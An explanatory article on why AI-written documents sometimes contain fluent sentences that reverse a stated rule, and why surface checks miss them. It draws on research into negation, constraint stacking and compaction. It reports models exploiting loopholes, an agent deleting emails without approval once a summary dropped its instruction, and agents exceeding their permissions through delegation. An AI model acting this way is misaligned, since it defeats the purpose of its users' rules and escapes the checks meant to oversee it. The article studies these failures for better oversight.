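# Plausible sentences that contradict a stated rule in AI-written documents, and why surface checks miss them

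## What a quiet rule reversal is

People now routinely give a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and writing assistants, a set of rules and ask it to write documents that follow them. A rule reversal is a sentence in such a document whose meaning conflicts with a governing rule (an instruction, policy or recorded decision that the text has to follow), but which reads as if it belongs there. The reversal is quiet because nothing in the sentence's grammar or tone signals it, so a reader has to compare the sentence with the rule to notice the conflict.

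Suppose a shop has this rule: "Refunds go only to the original card; store credit is never offered." A manager gives the rule to a model and asks for a document set, meaning several documents that follow the same rules. The set consists of a website policy, a public FAQ and a script for phone staff. The policy and the FAQ repeat the rule correctly, but the script includes this line halfway down: "If the original card has expired, the agent can offer store credit instead."

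The line fits its surroundings well and reuses the rule's nouns. Phone scripts are full of if-clauses because callers bring awkward cases, and an expired card is a typical one. The rule names the card as the only destination for the money but gives no procedure for a card that no longer works. A helpful script needs some sentence at that point, and plenty of shops would offer store credit.

It nevertheless undoes both halves of the rule. "Only" rules out any other destination for a refund, and "never" rules out an exception for expired cards. Deontic logic, the study of obligation and permission, has terms for this change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five statuses that an act can have: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible (one may leave it undone) and optional. Offering store credit is impermissible under the rule but permissible in one case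 under the script. A better test than whether someone can obey both texts is whether the sentence gives an act a status that the rule denies it. The first test is too weak because an agent could obey both texts by never offering store credit.

de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, faced a similar choice with statements of fact. On a strict logical definition two sentences contradict each other when no possible world makes both true. They preferred a looser one, that the two are extremely unlikely to be true together, and they required both to concern the same event. That requirement matters for rules too. A line about store credit as a prize in a competition shares words with the refund rule and reverses nothing.

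### The forms a reversal takes

| Form | Governing rule | Reversed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Store credit is never offered. | Store credit is always offered. |
| Obligation turned into permission | Agents must confirm the order number. | Agents may confirm the order number. |
| Swapped parties | The shop pays the return postage. | The customer pays the return postage. |
| Changed quantity | Customers have 30 days to return an item. | Customers have 14 days to return an item. |
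| Changed scope | The return window covers all orders. | The return window covers online orders only. |
| Changed time order | Inspect the item, then issue the refund. | Issue the refund, then inspect the item. |
| Invented exception | Store credit is never offered. | If the card has expired, the agent can offer store credit. |

Most of these reversals are minimal edits, changes of one or two words that alter what a sentence requires. Frias (2026) explains why in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Negating an instruction, weakening it or changing its number adds or swaps a word and keeps the rest, whereas a faithful restatement in fresh words replaces nearly everything. He measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In his test sentences, natural reversals scored about 0.72 against their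 originals and faithful full rewrites about 0.06. He tested only ten pairs per condition, all from one project, but the pattern probably holds more widely because it comes from how people write.

A polarity flip can happen without the word "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) separates explicit negation, which adds an operator such as "not", from lexical negation, where the negation is part of a word's meaning. In one of Frias's pairs, "withhold the study drug" becomes "administer the study drug".

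Changing "must" to "may" looks mild, and how bad it is depends on what "may" means. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words for internet standards: MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows that valid reasons may exist to ignore the item, and MAY marks something truly optional. Everyday "may" is looser. One could argue that "agents may confirm the order number" leaves the duty in place, because whatever is obligatory is also permissible. But an agent on the phone will read it as a choice and skip the check on some calls, even though the shop wanted it on every call.

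A sentence can reverse a rule by swapping the parties, even if it uses the same words. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". The forum post *Goal-Oriented Factual Inversion* describes a board memo in which a model gave the client the rights that the contract gave the company. When a quantity changes, whether it contradicts the rule depends on the direction of the change. "Over 100" and "200" are compatible, and a script that tells agents to answer within one day does not break a rule that allows them two. But a sentence that offers fourteen days does contradict a rule that grants thirty, because it takes away some of the time granted.

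*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) lists six types of contradiction in contracts and company policies, which overlap with those in the table: temporal, numerical, authority (a different issuer), process, specificity ("applies globally" against "applies only to APAC") and "policy reversal", which there means only direct negation. Neither list includes how often models produce each type. The nearest figures are for contradictions written by people. Among 131 contradictory pairs that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, 29% involved numbers, about 21% subtle contrasts between words and about 18% explicit negation. These proportions will not carry over to policies, because news reports revise death tolls and policies do not, but they do suggest that searching for a stray "not" would miss most contradictions.

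An invented exception is the hardest form to see, because it contradicts the rule by adding to it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports an observed case close to the refund example. The paper studies the handoff notes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) write for a successor. In the record, Ben Mehta approved a rename at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The model gpt-oss-20b wrote in its summary that he had "approved but added a condition", that the maintenance window open first. This is a single example, and the paper labels it AI-confirmed, so it rests partly on another model's reading.

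### Neighbouring errors

Fabrications, omissions and format errors can all do harm, but a reviewer can find them without asking whether a sentence has reversed a rule. If the script promised refunds "within three working days" and nobody had set a time, that would be a fabrication, because the claim would have no support but wouldn't contradict a rule. Leaving store credit out of an FAQ altogether is an omission. Writing a 600-word script when the manager asked for 400 words is a format error.

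Contradiction between two statements in the text is easier to confuse with reversal, because a reversal often causes one. In the refund example, the FAQ and the script disagree. If the model had put the store-credit exception into all three documents, they would agree with one another but all break the rule, and a search for internal conflict would find nothing. Even when a search does find a conflict, the reader needs the governing rule to tell which statement is wrong.

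Stretching a rule is different from reversing it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, use the example of a worker asked to put "some paper" in the printer. Filling the tray is compliance, refusing is non-compliance, and adding one sheet is a loophole, because it satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. The paper shows that models also exploit loopholes. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told to keep as many objects as possible and a user then asked for "some", it gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, although it answered correctly, when asked, that the user wanted more than one. A refund script would stretch its rule in a similar way if it sent the money to the card and added a "goodwill voucher" for the delay. Whether that voucher counts as store credit is debatable, but the expired-card line clearly contradicts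 the rule.

Research on hallucination, the usual name for plausible but wrong or unfaithful model output, makes most of these distinctions but has no separate category for rule reversal. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eleven types of hallucination. Its category for unmet task requirements covers format, length, subject and tone but expressly excludes contradictions in content, and a separate category covers output that contradicts the input. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has one class for breaking explicit instructions and another for conflict with source material. By those definitions, the store-credit line would belong to the first class if the manager typed the rule as an instruction, and to the second if she attached it as a policy document. A published rate for either class therefore combines reversals with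 other errors, such as missed word limits or unsupported claims.

### What makes a case disputable

The word "never" settles the store-credit case, but many rules are less clear. If the rule were "refund customers promptly" and the script gave a refund time of ten working days, reasonable people would disagree about whether the script broke the rule. Lawyers have long argued over such cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits the 1958 debate over an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. H.L.A. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones; Lon Fuller replied that the language of a rule can never determine the outcome by itself.

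He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ambiguity enters the rules for language models both when someone writes a rule and when someone applies it. "Minimize harm", for instance, might cover only physical injury or might also cover a damaged reputation. They had a panel of interpreters judge compliance in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The panel agreed more often when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told it which method of interpretation to use. Some of the disagreement about violations therefore comes from the rule's wording and the reader's method, so a study that counts reversals under vague rules is partly counting differences between readers.

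A legitimate exception can also make an apparent reversal correct. For example, the finance department may have decided last month that customers with expired cards may have store credit, and the manager forgot to pass this on. The script is then right by luck, and a reviewer who knows only the old rule will wrongly flag it. Rules that use "should" in Bradner's sense already allow for exceptions. Rules can also conflict. If a second rule requires every refund to reach the customer within five days, the model may be unable to satisfy both rules when a card has expired, and it can tell which to follow only if someone has ranked them.

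### How a model writes, and how people check the result

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats. The stated rule is part of that earlier text, so it shifts the probabilities, often strongly, but the basic procedure includes no step that compares the finished sentence with the rule. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer and may make the comparison there, though they generate that reasoning in the same way.

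Researchers summarise how predictable a text of N tokens is to a model by its perplexity:

$$PP = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \cdot \frac{1}{p_2} \cdots \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Each p is the probability that the model gave to one token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity means fluent, expected text, but fluent text can still contain contradictions. When Mantravadi and colleagues planted contradictions in synthetic legal documents, they rejected any document whose perplexity exceeded 22 and allowed only a small rise over the original, roughly 5% where a document contradicted itself. The documents read well enough that human evaluators spotted the contradiction in only 43% of cases.

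Automatic checks on such text fall into four families, of which keyword and format tests are the simplest. The best-known collection of these tests is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It covers 25 types of "verifiable instruction", each of which a short deterministic program can check. *IndicIFEval* (2026) adapts the benchmark to Indian languages, and its list of instruction types includes required words, forbidden words, the number of bullet points and the number of words.

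A shop might test its script this way. Each line about refunds must contain "original card" and "store credit", must not contain "cash" or "gift card", and must stay under 20 words. The expired-card line passes because it contains both required phrases and neither forbidden one, and is 13 words long.

Banning the phrase "store credit" would catch the line, but it would also reject "store credit is never offered", the sentence that the policy and FAQ most need. Banning only "can offer store credit" would catch the line and allow the rule, but it would miss "store credit is available if the card has expired". *The Compliance Gap* (2026) says that code can settle compliance in such tests without anyone having to judge, but that they work only for instructions whose compliance shows in the output text. The violation in the refund case does show in the text, but the test still fails because the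 violation depends on what the words mean together.

Similarity scores measure how alike two texts are. The one that can be worked out by hand is lexical overlap, the share of words the texts have in common. The rule and the expired-card line each have 12 distinct words. They share five ("the", "original", "card", "store", "credit") out of 19 distinct words in total, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.26. Changing "can offer" to "cannot offer" makes the line obey the rule but leaves the index at 0.26. For "inspect the item, then issue the refund" and its reversal, the index is exactly 1, the same as for a perfect copy.

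Embedding similarity is meant to do better. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the program compares the cosine of the angle between the two lists with a fixed threshold. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Frias found software that ships with thresholds such as 0.80 and 0.95, and one deployed check that approved the "administer the study drug" sentence at 0.96. Keyword tests and similarity scores are both surface checks, meaning they test a text's form and not whether the rule still holds.

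An entailment model is a classifier meant to compare the meaning of two texts. It labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it or neutral towards it, a task called natural language inference (NLI). The model should label the refund rule and the expired-card line a contradiction, but it can only do so if it receives them as a pair. Comparing every sentence with every other takes a lot of compute, so Mantravadi and colleagues first kept the five most similar candidates for each sentence and dropped sentences of fewer than ten words. If the shop had written "Store credit is never offered" as a separate rule, that filter would have removed it before the classifier ran, because it has only five words.

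An AI judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a text meets a requirement, or to score how well it does. The *LegalWiz* pipeline prompts GPT-4o to decide whether two statements can both be true at once, and GPT-4o returns a verdict, a justification and a confidence score. A judge can process the whole script along with the rule and any recorded exceptions, which is hard for a classifier built for pairs of sentences. The judge produces its verdict through the same kind of next-token prediction that produced the store-credit line.

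## Theory: why a likely sentence can go against its rule

A model can write the store-credit line with the refund rule in plain view, and the way it arrives at its next-token probabilities shows how. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z is a token's score, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero, every token has a nonzero probability, however low its score. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one.

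A rule in the prompt can greatly lower a token's score, but the model can still choose that token. Constrained decoding prevents this by using software outside the model to set the token's score to minus infinity before the next token is drawn. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares the two approaches in the game Taboo, where players describe a word without using it or any of the related words on a list. When gpt-oss-20b had no list of forbidden words, only 24.7% of its descriptions avoided them. With the list in the prompt, 82.5% did, or 92.3% if the model reasoned first. With constrained decoding, the figure was close to 100%.

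The shop's documents need the phrase "store credit" to state the rule, so banning it would fail here, as it would in the keyword test.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the script so far reads "If the original card has expired, the agent", and only three continuations are possible, each treated as one choice. Common practice gives "can offer store credit" the highest score. The rule lowers that score by 4 points and doesn't change the other two.

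| Continuation | Score without the rule | Probability | Score with the rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can offer store credit | 3 | 84% | −1 | 9% |
| should pass the call to a supervisor | 1 | 11% | 1 | 67% |
| cannot offer store credit | 0 | 4% | 0 | 24% |

The rule has had a large effect, but nine scripts in a hundred would still contain the reversal. If a document set had ten places like this one and the draws were independent, the chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Real draws aren't independent, because each sentence depends on the ones before it, so the true figure could be quite different.

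Always taking the most likely continuation would avoid the reversal here only because the rule's effect was so large. If the rule had taken off 1 point instead of 4, the reversal would still have a probability of 67%, and the model would write it every time. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the most likely ones that together reach 90%. With the rule in the prompt, that cut would remove the reversal. Without the rule, it would remove "cannot offer store credit". The cut depends only on probability, so it helps only when the rule has already made the reversal unlikely.

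A real model generates a sentence token by token, which makes the reversal harder to prevent. "Can" breaks no rule, since the sentence might continue "can only refund the original card", and neither does "offer". The sentence breaks the rule only when the model adds "store credit", and by then "offer" already needs an object.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this kind of contest in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the probability P₀ that the model would give that answer. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers per prompt. The chance of a violation rose with the word's original probability, roughly as

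$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76P_0}}$$

The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when the original probability was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more, though individual prompts varied widely around this trend. The 44% is probably too high for ordinary rules, because banning the only correct answer leaves the model with nothing good to write, whereas the refund script had acceptable alternatives.

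### Prior knowledge that contradicts the input

The 84% in the invented table stands for what a model has learned in training about how shops behave. If such knowledge competes with the prompt, a model should be less faithful to input that conflicts with that knowledge. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* and found little support for it.

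The researchers started from local Czech and Slovak facts in the form "subject | predicate | object". They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other entities of the same type, and fictional versions with made-up entities. Nine open-weight models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, turned the facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. An AI judge, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input.

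On 912 matched items, the judge Kimi scored texts from counterfactual input 0.049 points lower than texts from factual input, which averaged 4.49. The penalty for fictional input was 0.030. Telling the models to treat all the input as authoritative made almost no difference. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, but it agreed less well with human annotators. Kimi still scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than the humans did and counterfactual texts only 0.16 points higher, and that 0.19-point gap is larger than the 0.049-point penalty.

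The pull does appear in individual cases. Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the real date, despite an instruction to preserve every value. This error is close to a rule reversal. Kimi flagged relations written in the wrong direction, the error most like swapped parties, in under 1% of the two largest models' outputs, whether or not the models had classified the input as true.

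The choice of facts may have kept the penalty small. The best model correctly sorted only 54% of the inputs into factual, fictional and counterfactual, compared with about 33% for guessing, so it often had little knowledge that conflicted with the input. Training data probably contains far more refund policies than accounts of Czech pop albums. The task also differed, because the models had to restate the input, while the store-credit line filled a gap in the rule. The study is therefore evidence against a general tendency to override the prompt, but a strong convention could still lead a model to contradict a rule that gives no procedure.

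### Attention to the rule

Another proposal is that the rule loses influence as the text grows because the model stops attending to it. Most current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight and pass information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. If lack of attention caused violations, the rule's tokens should have low weights when the output breaks the rule.

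Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the opposite pattern in a different kind of failure. They took tasks that a model had already solved and derived five requirements from each correct answer, such as a minimum length or a word to avoid. When they set the same tasks again with those requirements stated, the model sometimes got the task wrong, even though its original answer had met all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of these tasks on average, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters still solved between 65% and 82%.

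In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs in at least 18 sentences, without using the word "metal". It correctly calculated the individual counts as 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122 and confirmed the wrong total in its closing paragraph.

To study attention, the researchers compared failed and successful answers to maths problems from seven models. At each step, for every attention head in the last four layers, they took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention, and computed

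$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{requirements' share of the tokens in that set}}{\text{requirements' share of all tokens in the context}}$$

A score of 2 means words from the requirements appear in the high-attention set twice as often as expected from the requirements' length. Failed answers scored higher than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end of the text.

"Failed" here means that the model got the maths problem wrong, often while meeting the requirements. In a related test with required keywords, the models satisfied over 94% of the requirements but kept only 84% of their successes. The result therefore can't show that a model gave a rule more attention when it wrote text that breaks the rule. It does make simple neglect a less likely explanation for failures under constraints, and it suggests a different risk, that requirements of form interfere with content.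 For example, a model could keep a refund script short and friendly, as the manager asked, but get the refund terms wrong.

Rana's data on actual violations of a ban don't support neglect as an explanation either. For the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, attention on "Do not" was the same in failures and successes, and attention on the forbidden word was almost the same.

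### Negation

"Store credit is never offered" depends on a negation, which language models have long had trouble with. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze tested models of the BERT generation, which fill in a missing word, and found that they struggled to distinguish a negated sentence from its positive counterpart. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2022 and 2023 which found that some models of this type do respond to negation if they have enough context.

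Zhou and colleagues' own experiments suggest how both findings can be right. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt they checked whether the model scored the right answer above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Six open-weight models got 92% to 97% of the positive prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. The shift was often too small to change which answer scored higher, as if the rule in the invented refund table took off 1 point instead of 4.

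The researchers then switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards, so the later layers could no longer bring in information from most of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They concluded that late layers contain a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog" that overrides the correct processing done earlier. These are the best results across all the layers they tried, so they slightly overstate the method's effect.

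Naming a forbidden thing can also make it more likely. In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability, but not by enough. Among failures with an original probability of 0.8 or more, the average drop was 0.19, compared with 0.90 in successes. Part of that gap follows from Rana's definition of failure, which was that the word appeared.

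Newer models handle negation much better, at least when they reason in writing. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could apply a specified definition of "not" to small logic programs, and audited their written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 262 auditable traces out of 480, and none contradicted the definition. The audit found no contradictions for the other two frontier models either, but open models did worse. Trouble with negation is therefore a plausible cause of reversals in small models, but a much less convincing one for the best current models. Some doubt remains because the logic exercise is entirely about negation, while in a refund script "never" is one word among hundreds. A model can also understand "never" correctly and still invent an exception.

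### Rules lost in summaries and hand-offs

All the explanations so far assume that the rule is still in the text the model works from, but in a long job it may not be. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states that anything compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps. If compaction discards the refund rule after the FAQ is written, the left-hand side of the invented table applies to the phone script, and store credit has a probability of 84%.

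In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem constraint drift, which they define as the loss of a safety-critical rule's operational force while a group of AI agents works. A rule has operational force if it is available when an agent acts, attached to the authority behind the action, checkable against the action's effect, and possible to reconstruct afterwards.

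They describe five modes of drift, which concern memory, authority, information flow, accountability and pressure to complete the task. In their example of memory drift, the rule "do not delete outside auth" (auth is a folder of code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In their example of authority drift, an agent that may only read files delegates the work, and the next agent treats the delegation as permission to edit live settings. Each agent can look compliant on its own, because it follows the version of the rule it received.

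This is an argument, not a measurement. The paper's one case study replays 4,979 recorded traces of agents handling private data. Filtering the final output cut leaks there from 27.2% to 2.9%, but leaks in messages between agents stayed at 68.8%. That is a good reason to check intermediate steps, but the study didn't track whether any rule weakened along the way.

Two other groups have measured the loss of rules in summaries. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted user instructions into long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and found that the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. They also asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of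 those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

Those were mostly small or open-weight models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The summary prompt asked models to keep constraints, but the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Models differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

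In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions, but they dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of feature requests. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it needs a prohibition only to continue correctly. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) likewise claims that compression discards exceptions to general rules and edge cases first. In the shop example, "refunds go to the original card" would tend to survive and "store credit is never offered" would tend to be lost. The agent might still recover the rule by opening the finished policy, if someone saved it as a file.

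Dropping a rule doesn't always lead to a reversal, because the model may still write a script that complies. Compaction also can't explain reversals in short documents, or cases where a model restates a rule correctly but still breaks it.

### Evidence about causes

Qi and colleagues compared failed answers with successful ones, but they didn't change the model's attention to the requirements to see whether the answers changed. Harder problems could cause both the errors and the extra attention. Or a model that has already made a mistake might attend more to the requirements because its working no longer leads to an answer. Measurements of uncertainty have the same weakness. Models tend to be less certain at inconsistent passages, but the difficulty of a passage could cause both the uncertainty and the inconsistency.

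A pattern that appears in nearly every failure may not explain the failures, since it can be just as common in successes. Rana found that the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

Interventions are stronger evidence. Rana also copied internal values from a run without the ban into a run with it. When the model had obeyed the ban, copying values in layers 20 to 27 of its 28 layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, while copying them in early layers had no effect, so the ban takes effect late in the computation. When the model had broken the ban, the late-layer swap lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely. Zhou and colleagues provided the same kind of causal evidence by switching off late attention.

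After compaction dropped an instruction, Wang and colleagues restated it in the next message and kept the summary and the mailbox the same. Sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100. The missing instruction was therefore one cause of the deletions, but restating it didn't prevent them all.

These interventions concern a banned word, the last word of a short prompt and an agent's deletions, so none of them tests a reversed rule inside a policy document. To find the cause of the store-credit line, a researcher could regenerate the script many times from the words "If the original card has expired", changing one thing at a time. The researcher could remove the rule, change "never offered" to "card only", or replace store credit with a remedy that shops rarely use. The number of reversals under each change would show which of the proposed mechanisms matters.

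## Experiments that vary the number of rules and the length of the text

In a simpler experiment, researchers give a model more rules or ask it for a longer text, then count the failures. This doesn't show what causes them. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and the same model can fail with seven rules in one study but handle dozens in another. Much of this disagreement comes from how each study defines success.

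### More rules in one text

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested models with up to 12 rules at a time. In her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, models write short texts under rules drawn from 36 types. With four rules, a model might have to write an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses only words of one to eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts each. Programs made all 369,753 rule checks, which avoided the errors an AI judge could add.

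With one rule, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. With eight, they met 41% of the individual rules, but only 5.7% of their texts met all eight. The share of texts that met every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

Some of these failures came from refusals or output limits rather than broken rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the feasible prompts that they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached its output limit, and raising that limit alone moved its 50% threshold from three rules to five.

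Success on rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, fell twice as fast as success on rules about words. Models avoided a forbidden word in about 90% of checks, even though many of those prompts contained several other rules. The refund rule is also a prohibition, but a model has to judge meaning to obey it, so the 90% figure may not apply to it.

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no text could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". There, models tended to include the required word and break the ban. When a ban on digits clashed with a rule that needed numbers, they mostly obeyed the ban. So models don't seem to have a general habit of breaking prohibitions that are still in the prompt, although summaries tend to leave prohibitions out.

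### How small failure rates accumulate

The collapse at eight rules could mean that rules interfere with one another, or only that each extra rule is another chance to fail. To find out, Vasileva measured how often pairs of rules failed together. The correlation, which is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for failures that always coincide, averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs. It was highest for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences can fail every rule about sentences at once. Individual rules did become somewhat harder to follow, with the average success rate on a single rule falling by about 8% per added rule, but most of the collapse came from the larger number of chances to fail.

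The same arithmetic applies to a long document that has to obey one rule in many places. Suppose a document set has n sentences that touch on a governing rule. The probability that all of them comply is

$$P(\text{all comply}) = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_n$$

Here each p is the probability that one sentence complies, given that all the earlier ones did. If that probability is the same for every sentence and doesn't depend on the others, the product becomes

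$$P(\text{all comply}) = p^n$$

With p = 0.995 and n = 200, this is about 0.37, so a model that gets 199 out of 200 sentences right would produce an error-free document set only about 37% of the time.

| Chance that one sentence complies | 10 sentences | 50 sentences | 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To have a 95% chance of writing 200 sentences without reversing a rule, the model would have to make that mistake no more than about once in 3,900 sentences. These rates are invented, because the benchmarks in this section don't measure how often a sentence reverses a rule.

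The formula also depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose that in one run out of ten the model has lost the refund rule, perhaps because a summary dropped it, and each sentence then complies with probability 0.95. In the other nine runs it makes no mistakes. Average compliance is still 99.5% per sentence, but now about 90% of document sets contain no reversals, and the rest contain ten each on average.

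In the most extreme case of clustering, each set is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 99.5% of sets are clean. If the failures were instead spread so evenly that every set contained exactly one, none would be clean. The average number of reversals per set, n(1 − p), is 1 in all these cases. A shop can therefore use a per-sentence failure rate to predict how many reversals it will get over many document sets, but not how many of the sets will contain one.

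When a model repeats the same tasks, its failures seem to cluster on particular prompts. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt in IFEval ten times. IFEval is a benchmark that uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 92.1% of the prompts on a single run. If its failures were independent across runs, it would have passed about 44% of the prompts on all ten runs, but the actual figure was 85.6%.

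Vasileva found a similar pattern by giving three models five attempts at each prompt. If the attempts had been independent, success could have risen by as much as 51 to 54 percentage points. It rose by only 22 to 24 points because the models often repeated the same failure in different words. A manager who regenerates the refund script may get the store-credit line again, because the script still has to handle the awkward case of the expired card.

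Even Vasileva's averages don't follow the formula exactly. If every text had the same 41% chance of meeting each of eight rules, fewer than 0.1% of texts would meet all eight, but 5.7% did. Much of that gap probably comes from averaging strong and weak models together, since a few strong models can produce most of the fully successful texts. Anyone using the formula should therefore work out p for one model and one kind of rule, not take it from a pooled average.

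### Longer texts and conversations

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer texts with VOLTBench, a benchmark in which models write documents of 5 to 500 sections. In one version, selected sections had to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword and follow a given theme. The 500-section task had 100 such sections, and no model delivered more than 40 of them. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

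Those numbers mostly reflect missing text. No model completed any request for more than 50 sections. When the task was a story of 100 sections, GPT-4o mini stopped after seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after two. Other runs skipped from the first few sections to the last. A reader can find these omissions by counting headings.

He and colleagues then used software to stop the model from ending the text before the last section, and to push it towards the next heading when a section was long enough. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the 100-section task from 445 words to 15,651, against a target of about 20,000. The test didn't include the letter, keyword and theme rules, so it doesn't show whether the extra sections would have obeyed them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, so the figure of 40 in 100 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

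In VOLTBench, Qwen2.5-3B had to write a 40-section diary. Its attention to the words that stated the requirements rose at the start of each new section, but after about 1,500 tokens it fell to almost nothing and the model began to repeat itself. This fits the neglect explanation better than the results on maths problems and banned words did. But He et al. treat the pattern as a correlation, and lapsing into repetition is a different failure from writing a fluent sentence that contradicts a rule.

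A rule can also lose its effect over a long conversation. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They removed any rule that models usually followed without being told, so the remaining rules went against the models' habits, much as the refund rule goes against common shop practice.

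In the simplest test, models received one rule in the first turn, and it never changed. Averaged over eleven models, accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given together at the start, and by 63% with three rules added one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the only model that was not open-weight, performed best. Its accuracy fell by at most 12% with a single rule but by 40% when rules accumulated.

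Some of the single-rule decline may have occurred because the rule was no longer in the model's context window. When a conversation outgrew that window, the software dropped the oldest turns, and the rule was in the first turn. Another version of the test avoided this problem because every active rule came from the previous 15 turns. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, and by 9% for Gemini.

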